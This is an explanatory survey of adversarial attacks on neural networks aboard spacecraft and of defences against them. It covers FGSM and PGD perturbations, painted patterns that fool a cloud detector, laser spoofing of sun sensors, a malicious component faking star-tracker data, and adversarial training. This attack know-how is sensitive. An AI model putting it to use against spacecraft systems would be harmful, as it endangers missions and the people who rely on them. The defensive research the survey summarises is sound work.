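# Adversarial training and explainable AI as defences against manipulated sensor inputs on spacecraft

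## Neural networks on spacecraft and inputs built to mislead them

Onboard AI means a machine-learning model that runs on a spacecraft rather than on the ground. Most such models today are neural networks. They take in camera images, radar data or telemetry (readings of the spacecraft's own condition, such as temperatures, voltages and wheel speeds) and produce outputs the spacecraft can act on, such as a cloud mask, a distance or a fault warning. Small deliberate changes to these inputs can make a network's output badly wrong, even when a person comparing the original and altered images would notice no difference. Engineers have proposed two main defences. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to manipulated inputs by including them in its training. Explainable AI, a family of methods that show which parts of an input drove an output, can help to detect the manipulation. Most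 of the evidence on both comes from simulations and laboratory mock-ups.

### What the networks do on board

The best-known use of neural networks on spacecraft is discarding cloudy images before transmission. Φ-sat-1, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite launched in September 2020, used a network to do this. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, credit the satellite with the first use of a deep neural network on a space-qualified AI chip. Such filtering could greatly reduce the data sent to Earth, because clouds obscure 67% of satellite observations, according to *Resource-efficient In-orbit Detection of Earth Objects* (2024).

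A second use is pose estimation, working out the position and orientation of a target spacecraft relative to the camera. A servicing vehicle needs this for rendezvous, the approach to another spacecraft before docking. The camera systems in ESA's *New tests for rendezvous and docking interoperability* (2026) are meant to guide such a vehicle from hundreds of metres away to within a few centimetres. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023), Wang, Aouf and colleagues trained a network for this task on computer-generated images of the Jason-1 satellite at distances from 60 down to 10 metres. On test images of the same kind, its average error was about 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

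Neural networks have the least flight experience in landing guidance. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) notes that onboard image processing already informs guidance decisions in planetary landing and hazard detection, but its table of missions that have flown machine learning contains no lander. Using a neural network to steer a landing therefore remains a future possibility.

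Fault detection works on telemetry instead of images. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) presents an autoencoder for the four reaction wheels that turn a satellite. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress normal readings and rebuild them, so readings that it rebuilds poorly are probably abnormal. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze (2026) got the best results by forecasting the next readings and raising an alarm when the real ones differed too much. This method scored 92.7% on ESA's anomaly dataset, using a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than missed faults. The experimental satellite OPS-SAT, which ESA launched in 2019, trained a fault-detection model in orbit.

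By 2026 satellites were using neural networks for a wider range of tasks. Φsat-2, the successor to Φ-sat-1, carries six applications, including detectors for clouds, ships and fires. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) reported in March that ESA planned to extend the mission by a year. In April the satellite YAM-9 used Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images, to find places that matched written instructions, such as infrastructure around railway hubs. Begeek's *Yam-9 prouve que l'IA peut fonctionner directement dans l'espace* calls this the first reported use of such a model in orbit. The Indian start-up TakeMe2Space has since put into orbit MOI-1A, a 14-kilogram satellite on which customers can run their own models, according to Spider's Web's *Nvidia poleciała na orbitę. Nie wysyła gigabajtów zdjęć, tylko gotową odpowiedź* (2026).

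All of these produce information for people, but in two other flights, reported in 2026 papers, a network's output moved the spacecraft. Lupu and colleagues trained a network on board a shoebox-sized satellite to find the Moon in thermal images, then used its output to keep the satellite pointing at the Moon. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) reports on a neural controller that kept a satellite pointing at its target while keeping a sensor away from the Sun, with results in orbit close to those of the ground simulations. In such a closed loop, an error in one frame turns or moves the vehicle and so changes the next image.

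Spacecraft make these decisions on board because bandwidth is limited and communication with Earth can be delayed or intermittent. A Sentinel-2 Earth-observation satellite generates about 2.7 terabytes a day, but its five ground stations can download only 1 terabyte, according to *OrbitChain* (2025); the rest can wait up to 30 days. Satellites in low orbit pass over a station quickly, and a six-minute contact at 100 megabits per second carries less than 4.5 gigabytes. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an operator on Earth cannot steer a landing there. Near Earth the delay is short, but a vehicle closing on its target may need a correction between contacts.

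The same constraints make errors harder to catch. Once a filter deletes an image, nobody on the ground can check whether the deletion was correct. A network steering an approach will have moved the vehicle before an engineer reads the log.

### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights and written collectively as θ. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Image models are often convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image.

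The loss, L, is a single number for how wrong the output is. In the pose network of Wang and colleagues it has two parts: Lp, the distance between the predicted and the true position, and Lr, the corresponding distance for orientation. The two do not share a unit, so training also adjusts two balancing numbers, σp and σr:

L = exp(−2σp)·Lp + exp(−2σr)·Lr + 2(σp + σr)

Without the last term, training could make both σ's very large and bring the loss close to zero however poor the pose.

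The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training computes the slope for every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images. An attacker can use the same calculation on the pixels, holding the weights fixed and changing each pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

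### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. Kaczmarek (2025), in *AI cybersecurity*, calls this an evasion attack and distinguishes it from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data before the model flies. An evasion attack changes only the model's input.

The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε = 0.01 allows a change of about 2.5 of the 255 grey-level steps in an ordinary digital image. Papers on these attacks usually require an ε too small for the eye to notice. That requirement matters less on a spacecraft than on the ground, because no person looks at the frame before the network's output takes effect. A small ε still helps the attacker, because simple image-quality checks are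 more likely to catch a large change.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and must work from its outputs or from a substitute model. The distinction is not strict, because an attacker could, as Kaczmarek describes, query a model, build a functionally equivalent copy from the answers, and use the copy to develop attacks on the original.

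The simplest white-box method is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ the manipulated one, and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each pixel's gradient with +1 if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and −1 if darkening it would. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient then changes by the full ε. The method needs only one gradient calculation per image, so it takes little computation.

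A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a target by multiplying each pixel of a 480 × 270 image, the input size that Wang and colleagues used for their laboratory tests, by a weight and adding the results. The image has 129,600 pixels. Let every weight have a size of 0.001 metres, some positive and some negative, so that turning one pixel from black to white changes the estimate by a millimetre. With ε = 0.01, a change to one pixel shifts the estimate by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is negligible. But the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so that all the shifts point the same way:

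129,600 × 0.001 m × 0.01 ≈ 1.3 m

These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real network. For scale, the simulated approach that Wang and colleagues built had a tolerance of 1 metre at its end point.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the image changes, and one large step along the initial gradient can miss the most damaging image within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller FGSM steps instead. At each step, the attacker moves each pixel by a fraction of ε, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit (the projection), and recomputes the gradient at the new image. Ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM and usually find a more damaging image for the same ε. A model that withstands FGSM may therefore still fail under PGD, so results against FGSM alone are weak evidence of safety.

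### Noise, glare and the domain gap

Spacecraft images are imperfect even without an attacker, and these imperfections can make networks fail. Sensor noise is the mildest case. If each pixel in the linear model above again changes by 0.01, but brightens or darkens at random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of pixels rather than the number itself. Here that square root is 360, so the estimate moves by about 3.6 millimetres instead of 1.3 metres. The change per pixel is the same size in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of signs.

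Glare can alter an image far more than an attack with ε = 0.01, and it can hide half the target. But its pattern depends on the position of the Sun and the shape of the spacecraft, not on the network's weights, so engineers can photograph or simulate it and add it to the training images. Wang and colleagues similarly trained their pose network on images with added blur, noise, compression and brightness changes, but FGSM still made the simulated spacecraft miss its target in some runs.

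The domain gap is the difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Pose networks are especially exposed to it because engineers usually train them on images generated from a computer model of the target. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) lists the step from synthetic to real images among the main difficulties. Du and colleagues measured a domain gap in cloud detection. They trained a model on Sentinel-2 images, which resolve details of 10 to 20 metres, and ran it on images from the Australian satellite Kanyini, which resolve 75 metres. Accuracy fell by 48.2%, to just under 40%, with no attacker involved. The effect depended on the task, as flood detection improved slightly on the same satellite's images. After the team adapted the cloud model with labelled Kanyini images, its accuracy exceeded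 97%.

Engineers can sample noise, glare and domain gaps in advance, and the average error over those samples is a useful guide to how a network will perform on the mission. It is of little use for predicting performance under attack, because an attacker uses the network's weights to search for the input that causes the largest error. A good score under noise and blur is therefore no evidence that the network can resist FGSM or PGD.

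Different causes can still look alike from the outside. An attacker or a reflection can produce the same wrong distance, and Kaczmarek adds that radiation damage to a processor can mimic the symptoms of a cyberattack.

### Hardening and detection

Adversarial training hardens a network by adjusting its weights on newly generated adversarial examples until it answers correctly despite them. In flight, the hardened network runs like any other and gives no warning when an attack succeeds. The other defence leaves the original network unchanged and adds an attack detector, a second model that flags manipulated inputs. The detector can use explainable AI methods to identify which internal features drive the original network's output. The idea is that a manipulated image changes which features these are, and that the detector can learn to recognise the change. The detector doesn't correct the output,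 so the spacecraft also needs a fallback.

ESA has funded work on both defences. The project description of ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control) sets out a method that uses explanations to detect attacks and distinguish them from innocent shifts in the input. It also proposes an extension to adversarial training that would make the network more robust. It includes a plan for validation on simulated and real data but no results. Wang and colleagues, a team from City, University of London (now City St George's) with two co-authors at ESA, built and tested an explanation-based attack detector for spacecraft rendezvous. They knew of no earlier work on attacks against spacecraft pose estimation.

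Kaczmarek, who heads the company OrbiSky Systems, addresses the space industry more broadly. The article's recommendations include test procedures for robustness against adversarial attacks, explainable AI for spotting subtle compromises and investigating incidents, and monitors that learn a model's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. The article does not recommend adversarial training, and it proposes detection methods without reporting experiments that test them. Kaczmarek also wants human judgement to remain part of mission-critical decisions, although the article gives signal delay as one reason human control of a rendezvous can be impractical.

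## How manipulated inputs reach spacecraft models and what they do

To mislead a network on board a spacecraft, an attacker must change the network's input. Some ways of doing this need no access to the spacecraft, while others need control of its software. The level of access also determines how precisely the attacker can set each pixel or sensor reading. Most experiments assume complete precision. The researchers take an image from a simulated camera, add a computed perturbation and pass the result to the network. These experiments measure the harm such an image would do, but do not show how an attacker would get it to the network.

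### Routes to the input

The easiest way to manipulate a spacecraft model's input is to change the scene in front of the camera. Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, call this a physical attack, as opposed to a digital attack, which needs access to the image itself, for instance in the computer's memory. Someone on the ground could paint or cover a surface that an Earth-observation satellite will photograph. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, imagine an attacker altering the markings on a ship at sea so that a returning rocket misjudges its landing. In a rendezvous, the camera views another spacecraft, whose surface the attacker would probably have to change before launch.

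An attacker using this route can change surfaces but cannot directly set pixel values, which also depend on the Sun, the viewing angle, the atmosphere and the camera. A faint pattern with ε = 0.01 would probably be lost among these effects, so a physical attack usually needs strong contrasts over a large area.

Shining light at a sensor also needs no access to the spacecraft, but it does need a line of sight and a great deal of power. Herman, Pinon Fischer and Mavris (2025), in *Sun sensor calibration algorithms*, discuss this threat in a survey of the devices that most small satellites use to find the direction of the Sun. In a basic design, sunlight passes through a pinhole at a height F above a detector chip and makes a small spot. If the Sun stands at an angle α from the vertical, the spot falls at a distance d from the point directly below the hole:

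d = F·tan α

Software measures d and calculates the angle from it. Light from a strong enough laser could make the software report a false direction. Shifting the measured centre of the spot by a tenth of F would change the reported angle by nearly six degrees near the middle of the field of view.

Researchers have fooled analogue light sensors with lasers. Doing so over long distances in space remains difficult because the laser light must be about as bright as sunlight when it reaches the sensor. Few studies have examined digital sun sensors. Herman and colleagues found that most sun sensors locate the spot of light with simple image processing and geometry. A laser could therefore deceive a satellite that carries no neural network, and hardening a network would not prevent this.

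A dishonest or infiltrated supplier could falsify data from inside the spacecraft. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) demonstrated this in NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. The simulated satellite ran NASA's open-source flight software, the Core Flight System (cFS). Its components exchange messages over a shared software bus, which checks the label and format of a message but not which component sent it. The team built a component that passed the usual integration tests and at first behaved normally. After a set delay, it switched off the star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars, and sent false orientation data once a second in the tracker's place. The ground software displayed the false data as genuine, and its logs did not show the substitution.

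The experiment covered one sensor, used no flight hardware or neural network, and assumed an insider who knew the satellite's interfaces in detail. The team did not measure how large a false reading would have to be to disturb the satellite's pointing. But the experiment shows that a component with access to the bus can replace individual values in a sensor's readings. Small satellites are especially exposed because their builders buy many modules ready-made and can seldom inspect the code inside. Such satellites made up 97% of all spacecraft launched in 2024, according to figures that Vanlyssel and colleagues cite.

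Falsifying the radio signal a satellite sends to Earth could mislead the people and models that process its images on the ground, but would not affect a model onboard. In one earlier experiment, researchers overpowered a satellite's downlink and inserted false wildfire images. The false signal went from a transmitter on the ground to a receiver on the ground, without passing through the satellite.

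The ground segment, meaning the antennas, control centres and computers that operators use to command a spacecraft, offers the widest access. Thummala and colleagues simulated two attacks using cFS and OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing AI in simulated flight software. In one, the attacker breaks into the ground systems, alters a landing-guidance model and loads it onto the spacecraft. The model was simple and predicted one component of a vehicle's change in velocity from the vehicle's other measurements. It was trained on data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket.

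The attack raised the model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to between 0.5 and 0.9. Steps of that size overshoot, so retraining increased the model's mean squared error from about zero to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵. An error this large means that training had broken down completely, which a routine check before loading the model would reveal. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an intruder could access than of how one could avoid detection.

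The other attack changed the input but not the model. Malware on the simulated spacecraft intercepted frames from the Perseverance rover's descent to Mars and added noise before they reached a crater classifier. It replaced each pixel value x with a random whole number drawn from a distribution with mean x and standard deviation √x, so a pixel of 100 usually ended up between about 90 and 110. The classifier, a stand-in for the rover's navigation system, had marked craters with more than 50% confidence before the noise was added, but failed to find them afterwards. The team showed sample images of this but gave no detection rates. Because the noise was random, the attack did not exploit the network's gradient. It shows that this classifier performed poorly on noisy images, a weakness engineers could test for without considering attackers.

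### Where pixel-exact changes are possible

To use FGSM or PGD as designed, an attacker must be able to set every pixel to a chosen value. This requires access to the data inside the spacecraft, whether through a supplier's component that handles the images or through software that an intruder loads from the ground. Paint and lasers don't give an attacker that control. Lighting and the camera's processing alter even a pattern projected onto a nearby target before it reaches the network.

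Besides precision, the attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel. Insiders could leak a model's weights, and an intruder could copy them from a developer's computers. Du and colleagues considered it realistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the cloud detector on Φ-sat-1, because its developers had published details of the model and its training data. Without such knowledge, the attacker must work from a substitute model. Thummala and colleagues expect perturbations to transfer between models more easily as missions share training data and open-source flight software.

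The attack would also be difficult in practice, because a hidden component would have to compute a new gradient for each frame before the network read it. The calculation also needs the target's pose, which a simulation supplies exactly but an attacker in orbit would have to estimate.

Thummala and colleagues raise a more basic objection to such attacks. Someone who can send commands to a spacecraft can delete the model or load a corrupted one, and so has little reason to compute subtle changes to its images. This objection is strong where the attacker has full control, but weaker where access is partial, as with a supplier whose camera module handles the images but cannot alter the network or fire the thrusters. It is also weaker if the attacker wants to avoid discovery, because operators would quickly notice a missing model but could mistake a series of slightly wrong distances for ordinary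 estimation error. The pixel-exact attacks in most experiments are therefore more plausible from a patient insider than from an outsider.

### Risk rankings and known incidents

*Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, February 2026) scores the risks to five uses of machine learning: avoiding jamming, shaping a satellite's radio beams, allocating frequencies, detecting abnormal radio traffic and detecting faults in telemetry. It adapts FRAME, an existing method that combines an attack's feasibility, its impact and the success rates reported in earlier research.

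They added weights for how easily an attacker could reach the model: 1.0 for equipment in users' hands, 0.7 for ground systems, 0.4 for the satellite's payload and 0.1 for its bus. "Bus" here means the part of the satellite that provides power, control and communications, not the software bus described above. Other weights raised the scores for satellites in low orbit and for private or research operators, and lowered them for geostationary and government satellites.

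Attacks on integrity, which make a model produce wrong outputs, ranked highest. Data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, appeared in some form among the top five threats for four of the five applications and averaged 8.42. Evasion, which manipulates a model's inputs and includes adversarial examples, ranked slightly lower. It appeared in some form for two applications and averaged 7.99. Shigol and colleagues considered attacks on privacy, such as working out which records were in the training data, a lesser risk.

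The weights are the team's own judgements, not measured probabilities. When the team tried other values, integrity attacks still ranked highest, which supports the broad order but not the exact scores. The low weight for the bus also depends on the assumption that tight integration keeps attackers out. The supplier attack in NOS3 suggests that integration can let an attacker in, although that attack needs an insider.

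The scores are less useful for comparing tasks. Shigol and colleagues describe anti-jamming and telemetry fault detection as especially vulnerable, yet they scored integrity attacks on them at 6.97 and 7.23, compared with 9.03 for beam shaping. None of the five applications uses a camera, so the ranking is of little use for assessing rendezvous or landing.

No attack on a neural network aboard a spacecraft in flight appears to be publicly known. Vanlyssel and colleagues make the narrower claim that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an onboard component faking telemetry in orbit. The closest precedent they cite is the Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing their operators normal readings.

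The absence of public cases is weak evidence that no attacks have taken place. In a November 2024 summary of its project on explainable and secure spacecraft guidance, ESA notes that cyberattacks on aerospace systems often go unpublished, in the hope of delaying or avoiding further hacking. It also cites a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory count of seven hacks against space systems between 2007 and 2016. The summary's examples concern data, commands and services, not AI models.

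### Rendezvous

Wang and colleagues measured the damage in the most detail. Their pose network had an average position error of about half a metre on unaltered images. They first applied FGSM to the whole test set, and the average position error grew with ε. The orientation error changed little between ε = 0.01 and 0.1, then rose sharply above 0.3.

The team also ran a closed-loop test to see whether the attack would make a spacecraft miss its target, which an average over separate images does not show. At each step, a graphics program drew the view from the camera's current position, the attack altered the image, the network estimated the pose, and a simple guidance rule moved the camera by up to one metre. The approach began 60 metres from the target satellite and was meant to end 10 metres from it, with a tolerance of one metre. An undisturbed approach takes about 50 frames.

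The team tried five values of ε and attacked 5, 10, 15 or 20 frames in a row, starting when the camera was 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 metres from the target. The camera missed its end point in 38 of the 120 combinations. Each cell of the table below shows how many of the six starting distances led to a miss, using the results in the 2025 journal version of the study.

| ε | 5 frames | 10 frames | 15 frames | 20 frames | All runs |
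|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 of 24 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 of 24 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 24 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 of 24 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 24 |

Longer attacks did more harm. Attacks on 5 frames caused 1 miss in 30 runs, and attacks on 20 frames caused 19. Attacks that began closer to the target also caused more misses, with 2 in 20 runs for those that began at 60 metres and 11 in 20 for those that began at 10 metres, where the approach should end. Early attacks probably do less harm because, once the images are clean again, the network's estimates improve and the guidance rule has time to bring the camera back on course. Wang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest within 30 metres of the target when the attack lasts 15 frames or more.

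Of the 38 misses, 26 came from attacks at ε = 0.3 or above, which alter the images enough that a simple quality check could probably catch them. The ten misses at ε = 0.05 are more worrying, because that limit allows a change of only about 13 of 255 grey levels.

Unexpectedly, the attack did more damage at ε = 0.05 than at ε = 0.1. Wang and colleagues do not explain this in discussing the runs. FGSM's single step may have overshot the most harmful image at the larger ε. Another possibility is that the attack raises a loss that combines position and orientation, whereas a miss depends only on the camera's final position. A large error in a harmless direction may then matter less than a smaller one towards or away from the target.

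Chance may also have affected the results, since the study reports no repeat runs. With ε = 0.1 and 20 attacked frames, the camera missed when the attack began at 40 or 10 metres but not at 30 or 20, which is hard to explain except by chance. The general pattern by duration and distance is therefore more reliable than any single result.

The results are a limited guide to a real approach because the guidance rule moves the camera directly, without modelling thrusters or the vehicle's mass. The rule also relies on the network alone, whereas a real spacecraft could compare the network's estimate with other sensors and its own recent motion. A miss in this test means only that the camera did not reach a point 10 metres from the target. The study does not report how often the simulated spacecraft would have collided with the target.

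All 24 attacks at ε = 0.01 failed, but the team used only FGSM, so the network may still be vulnerable to other attacks at that level. *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems* (Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, 2022) had already compared three attacks on a network that estimates the pose of an object in space. The first was an iterative version of FGSM, and the second, AdvGAN, trains another network to generate the perturbations. The third, which worked best, uses optimisation to search for the altered image directly. This ranking suggests that the FGSM results understate what a capable attacker with full knowledge of the network could do, but it does not show by how much.

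In *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations*, Khalil, Wang and Aouf (2026) cite vulnerability to attack as one reason not to use a single network to estimate pose directly from an image. In their system, a network finds known points on the target, and a geometric calculation then works out the pose and discards points that do not fit. An engineer can inspect these intermediate points, which the direct method does not produce. However, an attacker could still target the network that finds the points, and a set of points that all shift consistently might pass the geometric check.

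### Mars landing

The same ESA project tested a simulated landing on Mars. Three networks steered the lander in turn, one above 400 metres, one from 400 to 30 metres and one below 30 metres. The team had trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The networks issued engine commands using only camera images. Without an attack, all 300 test landings met the conditions for a soft touchdown.

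In one experiment the FGSM attack began at a random moment and continued until the lander touched the ground. At ε = 1/255 every test landing still succeeded. The project team concluded that the system's image feature extractor stays accurate under minor perturbations, but 1/255 is a single grey level, the smallest change an ordinary digital image can record. Success rates fell as ε increased, and strong perturbations led to poor guidance. The summary gives no landing rates for these stronger attacks, so we cannot tell at what ε landings begin to fail or compare the lander with the rendezvous system.

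Another experiment applied the attack for only 30 time steps, starting within the first 130, to see what happens after an attack has pushed the lander into a situation that never arose in training. Even clean images may then be unfamiliar to the network, so a short attack can still affect the landing after it ends. In the rendezvous simulation, the vehicle could often recover once the images were clean again. A lander has less opportunity to recover because it cannot stop its descent and try again.

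The landing tests used only computer-generated images. The team had a laboratory mock-up for rendezvous but could not reproduce a candidate landing site on Mars.

### Cloud detection

Earlier work on cloud detection concerns a different kind of attack. In 2021, Du and colleagues rebuilt the Φ-sat-1 network from its published description and trained it on Sentinel-2 satellite images. Their version labelled 95% of test scenes correctly. They then designed a painted pattern that would make it label a clear scene as cloudy. A satellite using such a network to filter out cloudy images would discard the scene, so a successful attack could hide an area from view without access to the satellite.

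This attack changes a few pixels as much as necessary and leaves the rest alone, instead of keeping the change to every pixel within a small ε. The pattern measured 100 × 100 pixels in a scene of 512 × 512. On the ground it would cover 4 square kilometres, less than 4% of the area the satellite would discard.

To keep the pattern physically possible, the team measured the light that 80 exterior paints reflect and allowed only mixtures of them. They then adjusted the mixtures to reduce a loss with three parts:

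L = Ψ + α·Φ + β·Ω

Ψ is small when the network classifies the scene as cloudy with high confidence. Φ is small when each colour in the pattern is close to one of the real paints, and Ω is small when the pattern resembles the surrounding land in visible light. The constants α and β set the weights of Φ and Ω. During the search, the team placed the pattern in 2,000 clear scenes at random positions and angles and varied its brightness, so that its effect would not depend on one exact view.

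The pattern can be camouflaged to look like desert to a person while the network classifies it as cloud, because the network and the human eye use mostly different light. The network uses three of the satellite's 13 spectral bands, and only one of these, blue, is also used in an ordinary colour picture.

The team tested the patterns on 400 other clear scenes. Accuracy without a pattern was 1.00 because they had selected only scenes that the network already labelled correctly.

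| Pattern | Accuracy on clear scenes | Average confidence in cloud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Any colours | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Mixtures of real paints | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Mixtures close to a single real paint | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Each restriction weakened the attack, but even the most restricted pattern hid nearly two-thirds of the clear scenes. The team tested the patterns only digitally, by inserting them into existing images, because they could not afford to paint 4 square kilometres and could not control when a satellite would photograph the site. They point out that some airports and solar farms cover a larger area. A real pattern would have to withstand weather, dirt and uneven paint, which the simulated changes in brightness may not represent well. The attack also relied on full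 knowledge of a network that the team had trained themselves, and they did not test whether the same pattern would deceive the copy on Φ-sat-1.

The attack was much less effective when four smaller patterns of 50 × 50 pixels, covering the same total area, replaced the single large one. Accuracy on clear scenes was between 0.62 and 0.87 with the four patterns, depending on how close together they were, compared with 0.19 for the large pattern under the same restrictions. Six small patterns, covering 50% more area, still left accuracy at 0.63 or higher. An attacker would therefore need one large continuous site. The attack also lost most of its effect on a version of the network that used all 13 spectral bands.

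## How adversarial training works

The networks that failed in the rendezvous and cloud-detection experiments had not been trained on attacked images. Adversarial training includes such images in the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and tested it on handwritten digits and small photographs. Most later research uses similar images, so its results show how the method behaves in general but do not predict how well it will work in orbit.

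### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues changed the loss that enters the average. For each image x with correct answer y, they count the loss at the worst image within ε of x:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, which can change each pixel by at most ε, and E is the average over all images. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, while the engineer tries to solve the outer minimisation.

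If training brought this quantity close to zero, hardly any image would have a harmful perturbation within ε. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. PGD finds an image with a high loss, but another image may have a higher one, so training minimises a loss that can be lower than the true worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training therefore gives no guarantee. Engineers can only measure its effect with the attacks they know.

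Mądry and colleagues found signs that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Another gradient-based attack is therefore unlikely to do much better, although the experiment cannot rule out rare images that PGD misses.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch, a small group of training images with their correct answers. The program attacks every image in the batch while holding the weights fixed. It then computes the loss on the attacked images and moves the weights to lower that loss. With K inner steps of size α and a learning rate η, the loop looks like this:

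```
for each batch of images x with correct answers y:
    x' = x + random noise between -ε and +ε
    repeat K times:                            # inner attack
        g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
        x' = x' + α · sign(g)
        x' = clip x' to within ε of x and to the range 0 to 1
    h = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ
    θ = θ - η · h                              # weight update
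```

The correct answer stays the same because a perturbation this small does not change what the camera was looking at. The attack has to run again for every batch because each update changes the weights, and a perturbation computed for the old weights may no longer cause an error. A fixed set of adversarial examples added to the training set would therefore soon be out of date.

Training updates the weights on the attacked image as it would on any other training image. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, justifies this by showing that the slope of the loss at the worst image is also the slope of the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the inner attack is approximate and many networks contain abrupt changes of slope. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way.

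Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 and seven inner steps. An ordinary network of the same design classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. The hardened network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Its accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, when the attacker had no access to its weights and computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy.

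### Why resistance costs accuracy

A classifier with two input features shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data. Suppose it must decide whether an image patch contains the target, with the answers coded as +1 and −1. Feature A averages +1 or −1 depending on the answer, and feature B averages +0.1 or −0.1. Both are normally distributed around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for A and 0.05 for B. B's averages are closer together, but B varies so much less that it predicts the answer better than A on clean data.

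The best ordinary classifier multiplies each feature by its average, divides by its variance, and adds the results to get a score. This gives A a weight of about 2.8 and B a weight of 40. A positive score counts as +1. When the correct answer is +1, the average score is 2.8 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 6.8.

Suppose an attacker shifts each feature by up to ε = 0.2. The average of A drops from 1 to 0.8, which is still on the correct side. The average of B drops from +0.1 to −0.1, the value it would have for the opposite answer. The score falls by 0.2 × (2.8 + 40) ≈ 8.6, to an average of about −1.8, so most answers are wrong.

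Adversarial training computes the loss on these shifted values. Any positive weight on B now makes the score worse, so training reduces that weight to zero and the classifier relies on A.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, uses A and B | 99.5% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, uses A only | 95.2% | 91% |

The hardened classifier makes about ten times as many mistakes on clean data because it no longer uses the information in B. The size of this increase depends on ε. With ε = 0.05, the attacker could weaken B but not reverse it, and the best classifier would give B roughly half its former weight.

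The example simplifies a proof in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The proof assumes data with one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and many faint ones that are almost perfect when pooled. If the attacker can reverse the faint features, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% under attack. More training data does not help, because even a network that had learned the data perfectly would face the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. However, the proof uses invented data, and a real task may have strong features that are accurate enough alone. Tsipras and colleagues also found that with few training images, adversarial training could raise accuracy on clean data.

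*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both at ε = 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gap was 8.5 points at ε = 4/255. These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons used a similar design when no figure existed for the exact one.

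A variant called TRADES lets engineers choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the loss into two terms:

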